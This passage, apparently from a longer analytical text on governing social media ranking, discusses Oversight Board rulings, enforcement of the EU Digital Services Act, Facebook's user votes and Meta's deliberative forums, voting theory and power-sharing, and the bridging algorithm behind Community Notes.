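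Meta must follow the Board's decision on whether a particular post should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may refuse them.

Board members assess a restriction on speech by adapting the UN treaty's test for governments to a company. Legality requires a rule clear enough for users to know what it forbids. The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work and that the restriction doesn't do more harm than good.

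One of the Board's first decisions, from January 2021, concerned the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Shortly before the ceasefire in November 2020, a user posted photographs of churches in Baku, Azerbaijan's capital. The Russian text claimed that Armenians had built the city and that their heritage there had been destroyed. It called Azerbaijanis "taziks", which literally means wash bowls but is also a pun on an ethnic slur. Facebook removed the post and the user appealed. The Board reasoned in four steps:

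1. **Facebook's own rule.** The company banned slurs based on national origin. Linguists whom the Board consulted confirmed that the word was a dehumanising slur in this context.
2. **Legality.** The user could have known that the rule applied, and had put punctuation between the letters of the word, apparently to get it past the detection software.
3. **Legitimate aim.** Facebook was protecting other people's rights to equality and safety.
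4. **Necessity and proportionality.** Most members thought removal justified, because the war had killed thousands of people and such slurs can feed violence. They doubted that a warning label or reduced distribution would have protected people as well. A minority thought the danger too remote to justify removing the post.

The Board upheld the removal. Its members applied the same treaty to the same post and still disagreed, as we would expect if the objection about differing interpretations is right. But the test narrowed their disagreement. They had to decide only how likely the slur was to contribute to violence and whether a milder measure than removal would have worked, not who built Baku or who should govern Nagorno-Karabakh. The Board also told Facebook to explain to users exactly which part of a post broke the rules, so that someone with a grievance about churches could express it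 again without the slur.

### The Board's limited power over ranking

Reduced distribution came up in that case only as an alternative to removing one post. Users can't appeal to the Board about how Meta orders their feeds or how much weight it gives to replies. The Board rules on only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, and judging posts one at a time would do little about structural harm even if it ruled on all of them.

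Oversight Board members have tried to examine ranking anyway. When they reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, they asked how the feed had affected the visibility of his posts, but the company declined to answer. They could only recommend that it investigate how its design choices had contributed to the tensions that led to the attack on the Capitol.

In December 2023 the Board considered a video of dead and injured children after a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Instagram's software had removed it. Once the Board took up the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen but excluded it from recommendations. The Board accepted the warning screen but found that the exclusion did not respect freedom of expression.

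That ruling treats demotion as a restriction that needs justifying. It could protect a minority whose evidence of abuse the software hides, or the former believers on the invented platform. But people harmed when the feed promotes posts that break no rule have no equivalent appeal. If the Board reviewed only demotions, it could end up protecting engagement ranking from limits without ever judging the ranking itself.

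In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a binding decision, the Oversight Board found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. Refugees generally can't vote in national elections, so this is a case where a rights-based body can help people whom a majority could ignore.

The Board's influence over Meta's general rules is much weaker. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the Board later complained that the company had acted hastily and published no human rights review. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a statement on how Meta had handled elections and the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*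 (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA applies to ranking directly, and Meta can't opt out of it while serving users in the EU. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026. These companies have four main duties:

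1. **Assessment (Article 34).** Each year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess "systemic risks" from its service, including its algorithms.
2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** It must adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing its recommender system.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** It must pay for an independent audit every year.
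4. **A feed without profiling (Article 38).** It must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

The law groups systemic risks into four broad kinds. The first is the spread of illegal content, and the second is harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and freedom from discrimination. The third covers civic debate, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, children and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Companies must also consider regional and linguistic factors, so a company whose moderators could barely read a language used on its platform would at least have to address that risk.

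In the notation used earlier, the Digital Services Act names kinds of outcome but sets no limit cₖ for any of them, and it mostly leaves each company to decide how to measure Hₖ. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid refused to let a monitor make these decisions about Meta. The EU's legislators let the companies make them first and had auditors and the Commission check the results.

This design makes sense partly because feeds change quickly. A limit that suited X's ranking in 2022 might have made little sense after the company rebuilt the system around Grok. A yearly assessment lets everyone learn from the previous one, much as Dobbe and colleagues recommend. But whoever writes the first draft chooses the measures, and a company has an interest in choosing ones that make it look safe.

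The breadth of the categories also worries defenders of free speech, who fear that the Commission could use a phrase such as "civic debate" to suppress opinions it dislikes. The law offers some protection, since companies must consider free expression when choosing measures and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Still, people who distrust the Commission have a reason to prefer measures that apply to posts regardless of the opinion they express, such as giving less weight to predicted replies in ranking.

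The DSA doesn't require companies to report harm separately for each ethnic or religious group. EU data protection law makes such reporting harder, because it generally forbids companies to process data that reveal ethnicity or religion without explicit consent or another special justification. This restriction protects former believers from the kind of list described earlier, but it makes it harder to show that a feed is harming them. A voluntary survey that oversampled minorities could avoid much of the problem.

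### What the assessments contain

The companies published their first assessments in late 2024. The assessments typically rate how likely and how severe each risk is, list the measures already in place, and estimate the risk that remains. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in 2025 and found that they focused too much on what users post and too little on design, including ranking. The groups also found little data on whether the measures worked and little sign that companies had consulted the people affected.

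National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly summary of the risks that recur across platforms. The first report, from November 2025, included illegal content, dangerous products, and threats to children and mental well-being, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a notice from the Polish regulator UKE. Such a list helps companies compare their methods, but it doesn't specify how much harm to a minority is too much.

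The Commission has found similar faults in individual assessments. It called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company had not properly considered outside evidence, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. It found that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of examining its own service. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress, another shopping platform, had judged its moderation by a single metric that made the results look better than they were.

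A company can repeat an assessment without learning from it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta had identified the risk but, in the Commission's preliminary view, failed to act on it effectively.

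### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The case concerned misleading "verified" badges, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not how X ranked posts. The cases below relate more closely to recommender systems.

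| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Temu | Inadequate assessment of illegal products, including whether recommendations amplified them | €200 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll | Preliminary finding |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Illegal products, some of which its systems recommended | €550 million fine |
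| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Harmful repetition in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still contest. A company that is fined must also fix the problem. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu agreed to assess its own platform, examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, and use "reliable metrics" to check its progress.

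The November case against TikTok is the most relevant to the objective of a feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the case as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. They deliberately examined videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules. They said a single video about dieting or sadness might be harmless, but hundreds in a row could damage a vulnerable user's mental health. Lubin and Gilbert would call this structural harm.

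The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They concluded that TikTok's tools for breaking up repetitive feeds were ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. They want the company to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would change the inputs and perhaps the objective, which goes further than capping one kind of post.

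Officials keep their exact testing methods secret to make the tests harder for platforms to game, but this also prevents a linguistic or religious minority from checking whether the tests covered its members' feeds.

The case also shows a danger in the holdouts that Lubin and Gilbert recommend. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users, including Nasca. The changes might not have saved him, but a regulator that required holdouts would need a rule for ending them once a protection appeared to work.

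Investigations take years, so the Commission has also proposed a fixed rule for children. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A fixed rule is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks, but this one would not specify what else platforms must consider or how much weight to give it.

None of the cases in the table concerns hostility between ethnic or religious groups. This may be partly because people agree more easily on protecting children or stopping fraud. A code of conduct on illegal hate speech, now part of the DSA framework, does set a threshold for companies that sign it. They undertake to review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. But this threshold measures how quickly companies moderate posts and does not limit how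 widely the feed spreads them before then.

### What a minority can do, inside the EU and outside

If a platform demotes a post by a user in the EU for breaking its rules, the user is entitled to an explanation and can complain to the company, then take the dispute to an independent body whose decision isn't binding. Users and organisations acting for them can also complain to a national regulator. But only the European Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, and a minority that thinks a platform's risk assessment ignored it can't make the Commission open a case. The law therefore gives minorities some protection from the majority of users, but little control over which risks regulators pursue.

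People outside the EU have even less standing. Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers systemic risks "in the Union", so Meta needn't assess the danger its feed poses to people in Myanmar or Ethiopia. A Tigrayan refugee in Germany could complain about what the platform does there, but her relatives in Ethiopia could not. They might benefit if a company changed its ranking worldwide to satisfy the Commission, but it could limit the change to users in the EU.

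People outside the EU can appeal to the Oversight Board, which accepts cases from around the world. But the Board mostly decides whether individual posts stay up, and it can't order Meta to change its ranking. The EU has power over ranking under the Digital Services Act, but the Act protects only people in the EU.

Other countries could pass similar laws, though they might define harm very differently. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, proposed that communities in each country should lead in defining harmful content, and that those harmed most should have the most say. They tested a way of consulting such communities in New Zealand. They also wanted governments to work with platforms to test how ranking affects users' attitudes towards harmful content, and the New Zealand government invited one company to take part.

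Giving extra weight to the most harmed groups would help prevent a majority from writing the definitions alone, but someone would first have to decide which groups those are. A small country such as New Zealand, with about five million people, may also struggle to make a global company cooperate, since the company would face no fine for declining an invitation.

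## User votes and citizens' forums on platform rules

A company can also ask its users directly what the limits should be. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let every user vote on some of its rules. Since 2022, its parent company, Meta, has instead invited samples of the public to discuss a question and then answer a survey.

### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left. Users protested, and the company backed down and promised them a say in future changes. *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the system it set up. Facebook would publish any proposed change to its main governing documents and invite comments. If more than 7,000 users commented, everyone could vote, but the result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active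 users took part. Three of Facebook's twelve proposals went to a vote.

| Vote | Users | Voters | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | about 640,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

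Facebook's first vote asked users to choose between the old documents and new ones that introduced the voting system. Turnout was about a hundredth of what the rule required, but Facebook accepted the result anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009).

Privacy campaigners forced the second vote. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reports 10,500 comments in English and another 30,000 on the German page, which a group called Europe v. Facebook had generated. This time Facebook applied the threshold. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces Facebook's announcement that the result was only advisory and that the company would adopt the changes.

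Facebook's third user vote was partly about whether to keep holding such votes. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that letting the number of comments trigger a vote had encouraged quantity over quality. He had already suggested in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that regulators now held the company to account in ways they had not in 2009. After 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents, Schrage thanked users for participating and announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the new documents would take effect that day.

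The two thresholds worked less well as Facebook grew. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that growth had made 7,000 comments easy to reach and 30% turnout harder. The number of voters needed rose from 60 million to more than 300 million.

Many users may not have cared about long legal documents. Others didn't know about the vote. Facebook said it had told people by email and in their feeds, but Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the last vote and found users complaining that the notice had gone to spam or that they had learned of the vote too late. Anyone who stayed away in effect voted for the company, because its proposals passed unless 30% of users turned out and most of them objected. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls this "dupe process", meaning the appearance of fair procedure with little chance of changing anything. That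 is a fair description of how the rule worked in 2012, though Facebook may not have intended it.

The comment trigger was the better part of the design because it let a small group put a question to all users. But users could only respond to changes that Facebook proposed, and the documents covered users' rights and data, not the ranking formula. A worldwide vote on ranking would have done little for the Rohingya, since all users in Myanmar made up only about 1% of Facebook's total in 2018.

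### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums use deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and have them discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts. Participants then take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the discussions, so researchers can tell whether the discussions changed people's minds. Meta's groups of eight to ten meet by video, and software from Stanford manages the queue to speak, prompts quiet members and intervenes if someone is rude.

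| Date | Where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | Climate misinformation |
| December 2022 | 32 countries | over 6,300 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents |
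| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | AI agents, with Microsoft and other companies |
| November 2025 | United States | 319 | AI glasses |

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the polling firm YouGov recruited people for the 2023 forum. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people who had signed up to take surveys on its panels, and roughly a third expressed interest in the forum. It set some aside as a control group and invited 3,974 to the forum, of whom 39% attended. It then weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, and by race in the United States.

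Chang and colleagues think the results generalise to the four countries. But fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part, and those willing to spend a weekend discussing Meta's products may trust the company more than those who weren't. The control group can't reveal this bias, because its members had also expressed interest.

A sample of 400 will include only about eight members of a minority that makes up 2% of a country, and most of them will be the only one in their discussion. They can usefully tell the other participants how a rule affects them, but eight survey answers show little about what the group as a whole wants. The 2023 analysis compares participants by gender, age, education and use of chatbots, but not by religion or ethnicity. Meta could oversample minorities, as Lubin and Gilbert recommend for health surveys, or let them meet separately first.

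### How opinions moved, and what Meta changed

The virtual reality forum mainly considered how far a platform should police private, members-only spaces. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, support for giving platforms access to video from these spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for making creators take a course in moderation if bullying kept happening in their spaces rose from 67% to 78%. Participants were warier of harsher penalties, with 43% wanting platforms to remove spaces where bullying persisted, up from 39%, and 45% wanting to ban their creators from making more, up from 38%.

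Participants in the 2023 forum discussed questions closer to a dispute over religious insults. After the discussions, between 61% and 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to draw on the views of the user's national organisations unless those views violated human rights or marginalised some groups. Only 30% to 44% wanted this regardless of how the organisations treated such groups. A majority may well vote to protect minorities in general. But the question did not specify a group or what people would have to give up to protect one. In 2017, many people in Myanmar might have agreed with the principle while denying that anyone was marginalising the Rohingya.

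At least 65% in every country also wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. In Spain and the United States, about 51% would still allow any chatbot to offend people if it had informed its users. These answers are compatible because a default can have exceptions, but they don't specify what counts as offensive.

Some apparent changes of opinion come from people forming an opinion for the first time. In the forum on AI glasses, the share of Americans who thought people should decide for themselves how to use them in public rose from 59% to 68% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). But the share with no opinion fell from 11% to 2%, and the average level of support did not change significantly. Support for having no rules at all did fall clearly, from 36% to 24%. Only 24% wanted companies to decide, although the company that organises these forums uses them to inform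 its own decisions.

Meta says the virtual reality forum contributed directly to "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for public worlds, although the forum's main question was about private worlds. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta writes that the chatbot forum guided its notices to users, its approach to chatbots' memory and its choice of a more neutral default style. Meta doesn't name any proposal it rejected, and its descriptions are too general for outsiders to tell what it would have done without the forum. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants that year preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. When the results came out, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the forums' findings and the Stanford lab promised to report back to participants, as *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative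 Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports.

Meta's *Governance Innovation* claims that the forums "place more control in the hands of users". The forums let users advise the company, but Meta chooses the subject and the countries and may ignore the answers. Facebook's votes, by contrast, could at least in theory have overruled the company. Meta lists no forum on what the Facebook or Instagram feed should reward.

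Discussion may still have benefits that a ballot lacks. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that discussion lastingly reduces affective polarisation, which is dislike of people because they belong to the opposing group. It also cites research suggesting that people more readily accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair. However, *Artificial Utopia* (2025) cites an experiment in which a citizens' assembly left people more polarised. Even if a forum reconciles 400 participants to a decision, millions of other people won't have taken part in the discussion.

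### Letting stakeholders build the rule

People affected by a system can also help to build it. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and has volunteers deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff design the rule for deciding which organisation gets each donation. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in, for example, distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of their judgement, and participants could check their own models.

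For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher a model ranks it. It then recommends the recipients with the most points to a staff member, who makes the final choice. The participants decided how much weight each kind of stakeholder should have, and gave the most to the staff.

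Participants had much more control here than in Meta's forums, since their judgements directly produced the ranking. But they all wanted hungry people to eat, and disagreed mainly about how to balance need against distance, whereas a feed has far more users, some of whom want to silence one another.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that recommender systems should be co-designed with users and creators, who would help define what a good recommendation is and interpret the tests. At present, they write, designers choose the goals and usually involve users only to test the results, often through experiments that record their clicks. Their proposal draws on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way to give workers influence over the technology in their workplaces.

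*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) considers people who are affected by a system they never use, a category that would include a Rohingya villager without a phone. It also cites research in which practitioners reported having little freedom to consult such people, even when they thought it worthwhile.

People invited to help design a platform may join after others have made the most important choices. Schelenz, Bison and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform*, describe an app that students were helping to design, with test sites around the world. Its creators acknowledge that the project must primarily follow European values and law. This gives every student strong privacy protection, but it also holds students outside Europe to limits their societies didn't choose.

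### When majorities go round in circles

Even if everyone could vote on a limit, the result might depend on how the organisers ran the vote. For example, a second invented platform might hold a vote on a limit on insults to religion. Three groups, none with a majority, have the following preferences.

| Group | Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Strict limit | Loose limit | No limit |
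| B | 35% | No limit | Strict limit | Loose limit |
| C | 25% | Loose limit | No limit | Strict limit |

Group B ranks the loose limit last because it expects moderators to enforce a loose limit only against its own members. If users vote on two options at a time, the strict limit beats the loose one by 75 to 25, because groups A and B both prefer it. The loose limit beats having no limit by 65 to 35. But having no limit beats the strict limit by 60 to 40, so whichever option the platform adopts, a majority prefers another.

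If majorities prefer a strict limit to a loose one, a loose limit to none, and no limit to a strict one, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If users first choose between strict and loose, strict wins and then loses to no limit. If they start with loose against no limit, loose wins and then loses to strict. If they start with no limit against strict, no limit wins and then loses to loose.

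In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and the method must turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow showed that it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
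- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count from the food project breaks the second condition. It gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Per 100 users, the strict limit gets 115 points, no limit gets 95 and the loose limit gets 90, so the strict limit wins. If the organisers take the loose limit off the ballot, no limit beats the strict limit by 60 to 40. Supporters of the strict limit could therefore win by adding the loose limit to the ballot, even though it finishes last.

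Majority voting can still work despite Arrow's theorem, because many sets of rankings produce no cycle. Suppose the options lie on a line from no limit through loose to strict. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycle, and that with an odd number of voters the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Group B's preferences aren't single-peaked, because it ranks the two ends above the middle. If it trusted the moderators, it might rank the options none, loose, strict. Loose would then beat strict by 60 to 40 and none by 65 to 35. In this case a credible promise of even-handed enforcement would do more to produce a clear winner than a more sophisticated voting method.

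Consistent voting doesn't help a permanent minority, though. On the platform used in earlier sections, where group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%, suppose A prefers no limit to a loose one and a loose limit to a strict one, while B has the opposite order. These preferences are single-peaked, so there is no cycle, but the option of having no limit wins every vote by 80 to 20. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can even be good for a democracy because they let today's losers hope to win later, a hope that group B doesn't have.

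A minority can lose in a similar way without a vote. Schelenz and colleagues quote a young person who said that posts by Latino friends about their own holidays got less reaction than posts about Christmas or Thanksgiving. A feed that promotes posts that get reactions may then show the minority's posts to fewer people.

### Sharing power between groups

Political scientists who study divided societies have long looked for alternatives to simple majority rule. Arend Lijphart proposed the best-known one, "consociational democracy", in the 1960s and 1970s. He began with his native Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals had lived largely separate lives but governed together peacefully. In his model, leaders of all the main groups govern in coalition, each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, groups receive public jobs and money in proportion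 to their size, and each runs its own affairs in areas such as schooling.

A council with members from each group might set a platform's limits. A permanent minority could then block a ranking change that would expose it to more hostility, a power that neither a forum nor a vote gives it. It could also set stricter rules for its own pages.

But vetoes protect whatever is already in place. Each of the three options for religious insults is some group's first choice, so if all three groups had a veto, the platform would keep whichever limit it started with. On most platforms, protecting the status quo would favour engagement ranking. Autonomy also has limits, because a rule on group B's pages can't stop posts in group A's feeds from inciting a mob against group B.

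Critics also object that power-sharing hardens the divisions it is meant to manage, because politicians who hold office as representatives of a group have a reason to keep that group distinct. Power-sharing also requires someone to decide which groups count. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves the three seats of its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. A platform that gave group B's seats to its clergy could exclude former believers in the same way.

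Lijphart's defenders reply that groups can define themselves, for instance by forming parties and winning seats in proportion to their votes. They add that in a society emerging from war, the realistic alternative may be domination by one group. This reply is strong where the groups are already organised and fear one another, but weaker on a platform whose users have many overlapping identities.

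### Winning votes across groups

Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, thought Lijphart relied too much on leaders' goodwill. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), he argued that leaders will compromise if they need votes from outside their own group. Nigeria's 1979 constitution tried to create such a need. To win outright, a presidential candidate had to come first nationally and get at least a quarter of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states.

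A platform could adopt a similar rule, under which a limit needs a majority overall and at least 30% support in each group. On the 80/20 platform, suppose 70% of group A and 5% of group B want no cap on religious insults. That position has 57% support overall and would win an ordinary vote, but it would fail under this rule because too few people in group B support it. A cap with quick appeals for wrongly demoted authors might get 55% in group A and 80% in group B, or 60% overall, and pass. Anyone who wanted a rule adopted would have to design it with both groups in mind. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, uses software to look for a similar kind of agreement across groups.

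The incentive works only if some members of each group will support a proposal from the other side. If nobody in group B will vote for anything group A proposes, the rule produces deadlock, and the platform again needs a default. With a low threshold, however, the majority can win over a few members of the minority and ignore the rest.

There is also little evidence from practice. Nigeria's first election under the rule led to a court case over what two-thirds of 19 states meant, and the army seized power at the end of 1983. Fiji adopted a ranked voting system in the 1990s, partly on Horowitz's reasoning, and had a coup in 2000, a year after first using it. Both countries had other troubles, so neither coup proves that the voting rule failed, but these cases give a platform little reason for confidence in such rules.

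Horowitz's approach seems to suit mild divisions, where people sometimes vote with the other group, but a group whose safety is at stake would need something closer to Lijphart's veto. A platform could combine the two by requiring cross-group majorities for ordinary limits and allowing a narrow veto over changes that endanger a group. It would still need an arbiter that both groups trust to decide which changes are dangerous enough to veto.

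### Does consensus hide exclusion?

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that agreement should be the goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus reflects the balance of power at the time and leaves somebody out. Presenting it as the result of reason makes the exclusion harder to see and challenge. She thinks excluded people may then turn to movements that treat their opponents as enemies to destroy. In her view, democracy should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who accept one another's right to fight for their views. She calls this "agonism", from the Greek word for a contest.

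Her criticism applies well to a forum that reports 73% support for inoffensive chatbots in Brazil, where 13% disagreed. Meta's summary of the lessons it drew doesn't mention those who disagreed, who may have included people whose jokes or politics others often find offensive. The adversaries she describes also resemble the parties to what Lubin and Gilbert call productive disagreement.

However, Mouffe has to exclude people as well. Adversaries, in her sense, share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean, so someone who wants to expel the Rohingya is outside the contest. She says little about institutions, and a platform needs some rule for ranking posts while the contest continues. The contest may also be of little comfort to a permanent minority, because it would always lose.

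Many deliberative democrats reply that they don't need everyone to agree on the outcome. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) summarises "meta-consensus", which Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek proposed in 2007. People can agree on which values are legitimate, which reasons are credible and which options to consider, and still make different choices. A comedian could accept that believers' hurt matters, and a believer could accept that mockery of the powerful has value, without the two agreeing on a limit.

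This kind of agreement might also make cycles less likely, because people who see an issue in the same terms are more likely to place the options on the same line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found some evidence for this in earlier deliberative polls. Preferences moved closer to single-peaked after discussion, but less on subjects that had already received a lot of public attention, as insults to religion usually have. If group B expects selective enforcement because it has experienced it before, there is no reason to expect discussion alone to change the group's ranking.

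Dryzek argued in 2005 that discussion in divided societies works best at some distance from the decision, where people can reflect without fearing that a concession will lose them a vote. This is a good reason to hold forums before a platform drafts its rules. But the forum then leaves the decision to someone else. If a majority or the company decides, a group can persuade everyone that its reasons are credible and still lose.

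## Community Notes: ranking by agreement across opposed groups

A platform can also leave the decision to a formula that counts agreement between groups. In X's Community Notes system, users can write a short note that corrects a misleading post or adds context, but the public sees the note only if people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. Users don't have to agree on what harm is or which values matter most, and neither a simple majority nor a moderator can publish a note.

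Bridging-based ranking is any ranking that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. It resembles Horowitz's idea that politicians should need votes from outside their own group, except that software works out who is on which side.

### From majority rule to bridging

Twitter launched Community Notes in 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note needed at least 84% of its raters to call it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026). But contributors tended to approve notes by political allies and reject notes by opponents, so a side with enough raters could publish any note it wanted. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm.

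Keith Coleman, one of the designers, recalls in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that COVID-19 was a good test for the product. The subject was polarising, and the designers wanted notes that people who normally disagreed would find helpful.

### How the software chooses a note

X publishes the code. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the model at its centre, which works roughly as follows:

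1. Contributors mark a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. The software sets aside notes with fewer than five ratings and contributors who have rated fewer than ten notes.
3. It fits a model that predicts each rating from the rater and the note.
4. It publishes the note if the note's own term in the model is at least 0.40 and the note passes several further checks.

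For a rater u and a note n, the model is:

> predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, and iᵤ is higher for raters who call most notes helpful. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term iₙ is the helpfulness left over after accounting for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. The software has no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible.

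Suppose 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B rate two notes, with μ at 0.3. Everyone is equally lenient, so iᵤ is zero. The software has already placed group A at +1 and group B at −1.

| | Helpful, group A | Helpful, group B | Helpful, all raters | Note term | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 25% | 85% | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 80% | 72% | 0.45 | −0.05 |

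For Note 1, the model must predict 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A note term of 0.325 and a viewpoint of 0.375 can produce both predictions, because 0.3 + 0.325 + 0.375 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.325 − 0.375 = 0.25. The old rule would have shown Note 1, which has 85% approval, and rejected Note 2. The new rule does the reverse, because Note 1's note term falls short of 0.40 and Note 2's does not. In this example, the note term is the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus 0.3, so group B's 20 raters together count as much as group A's 80.

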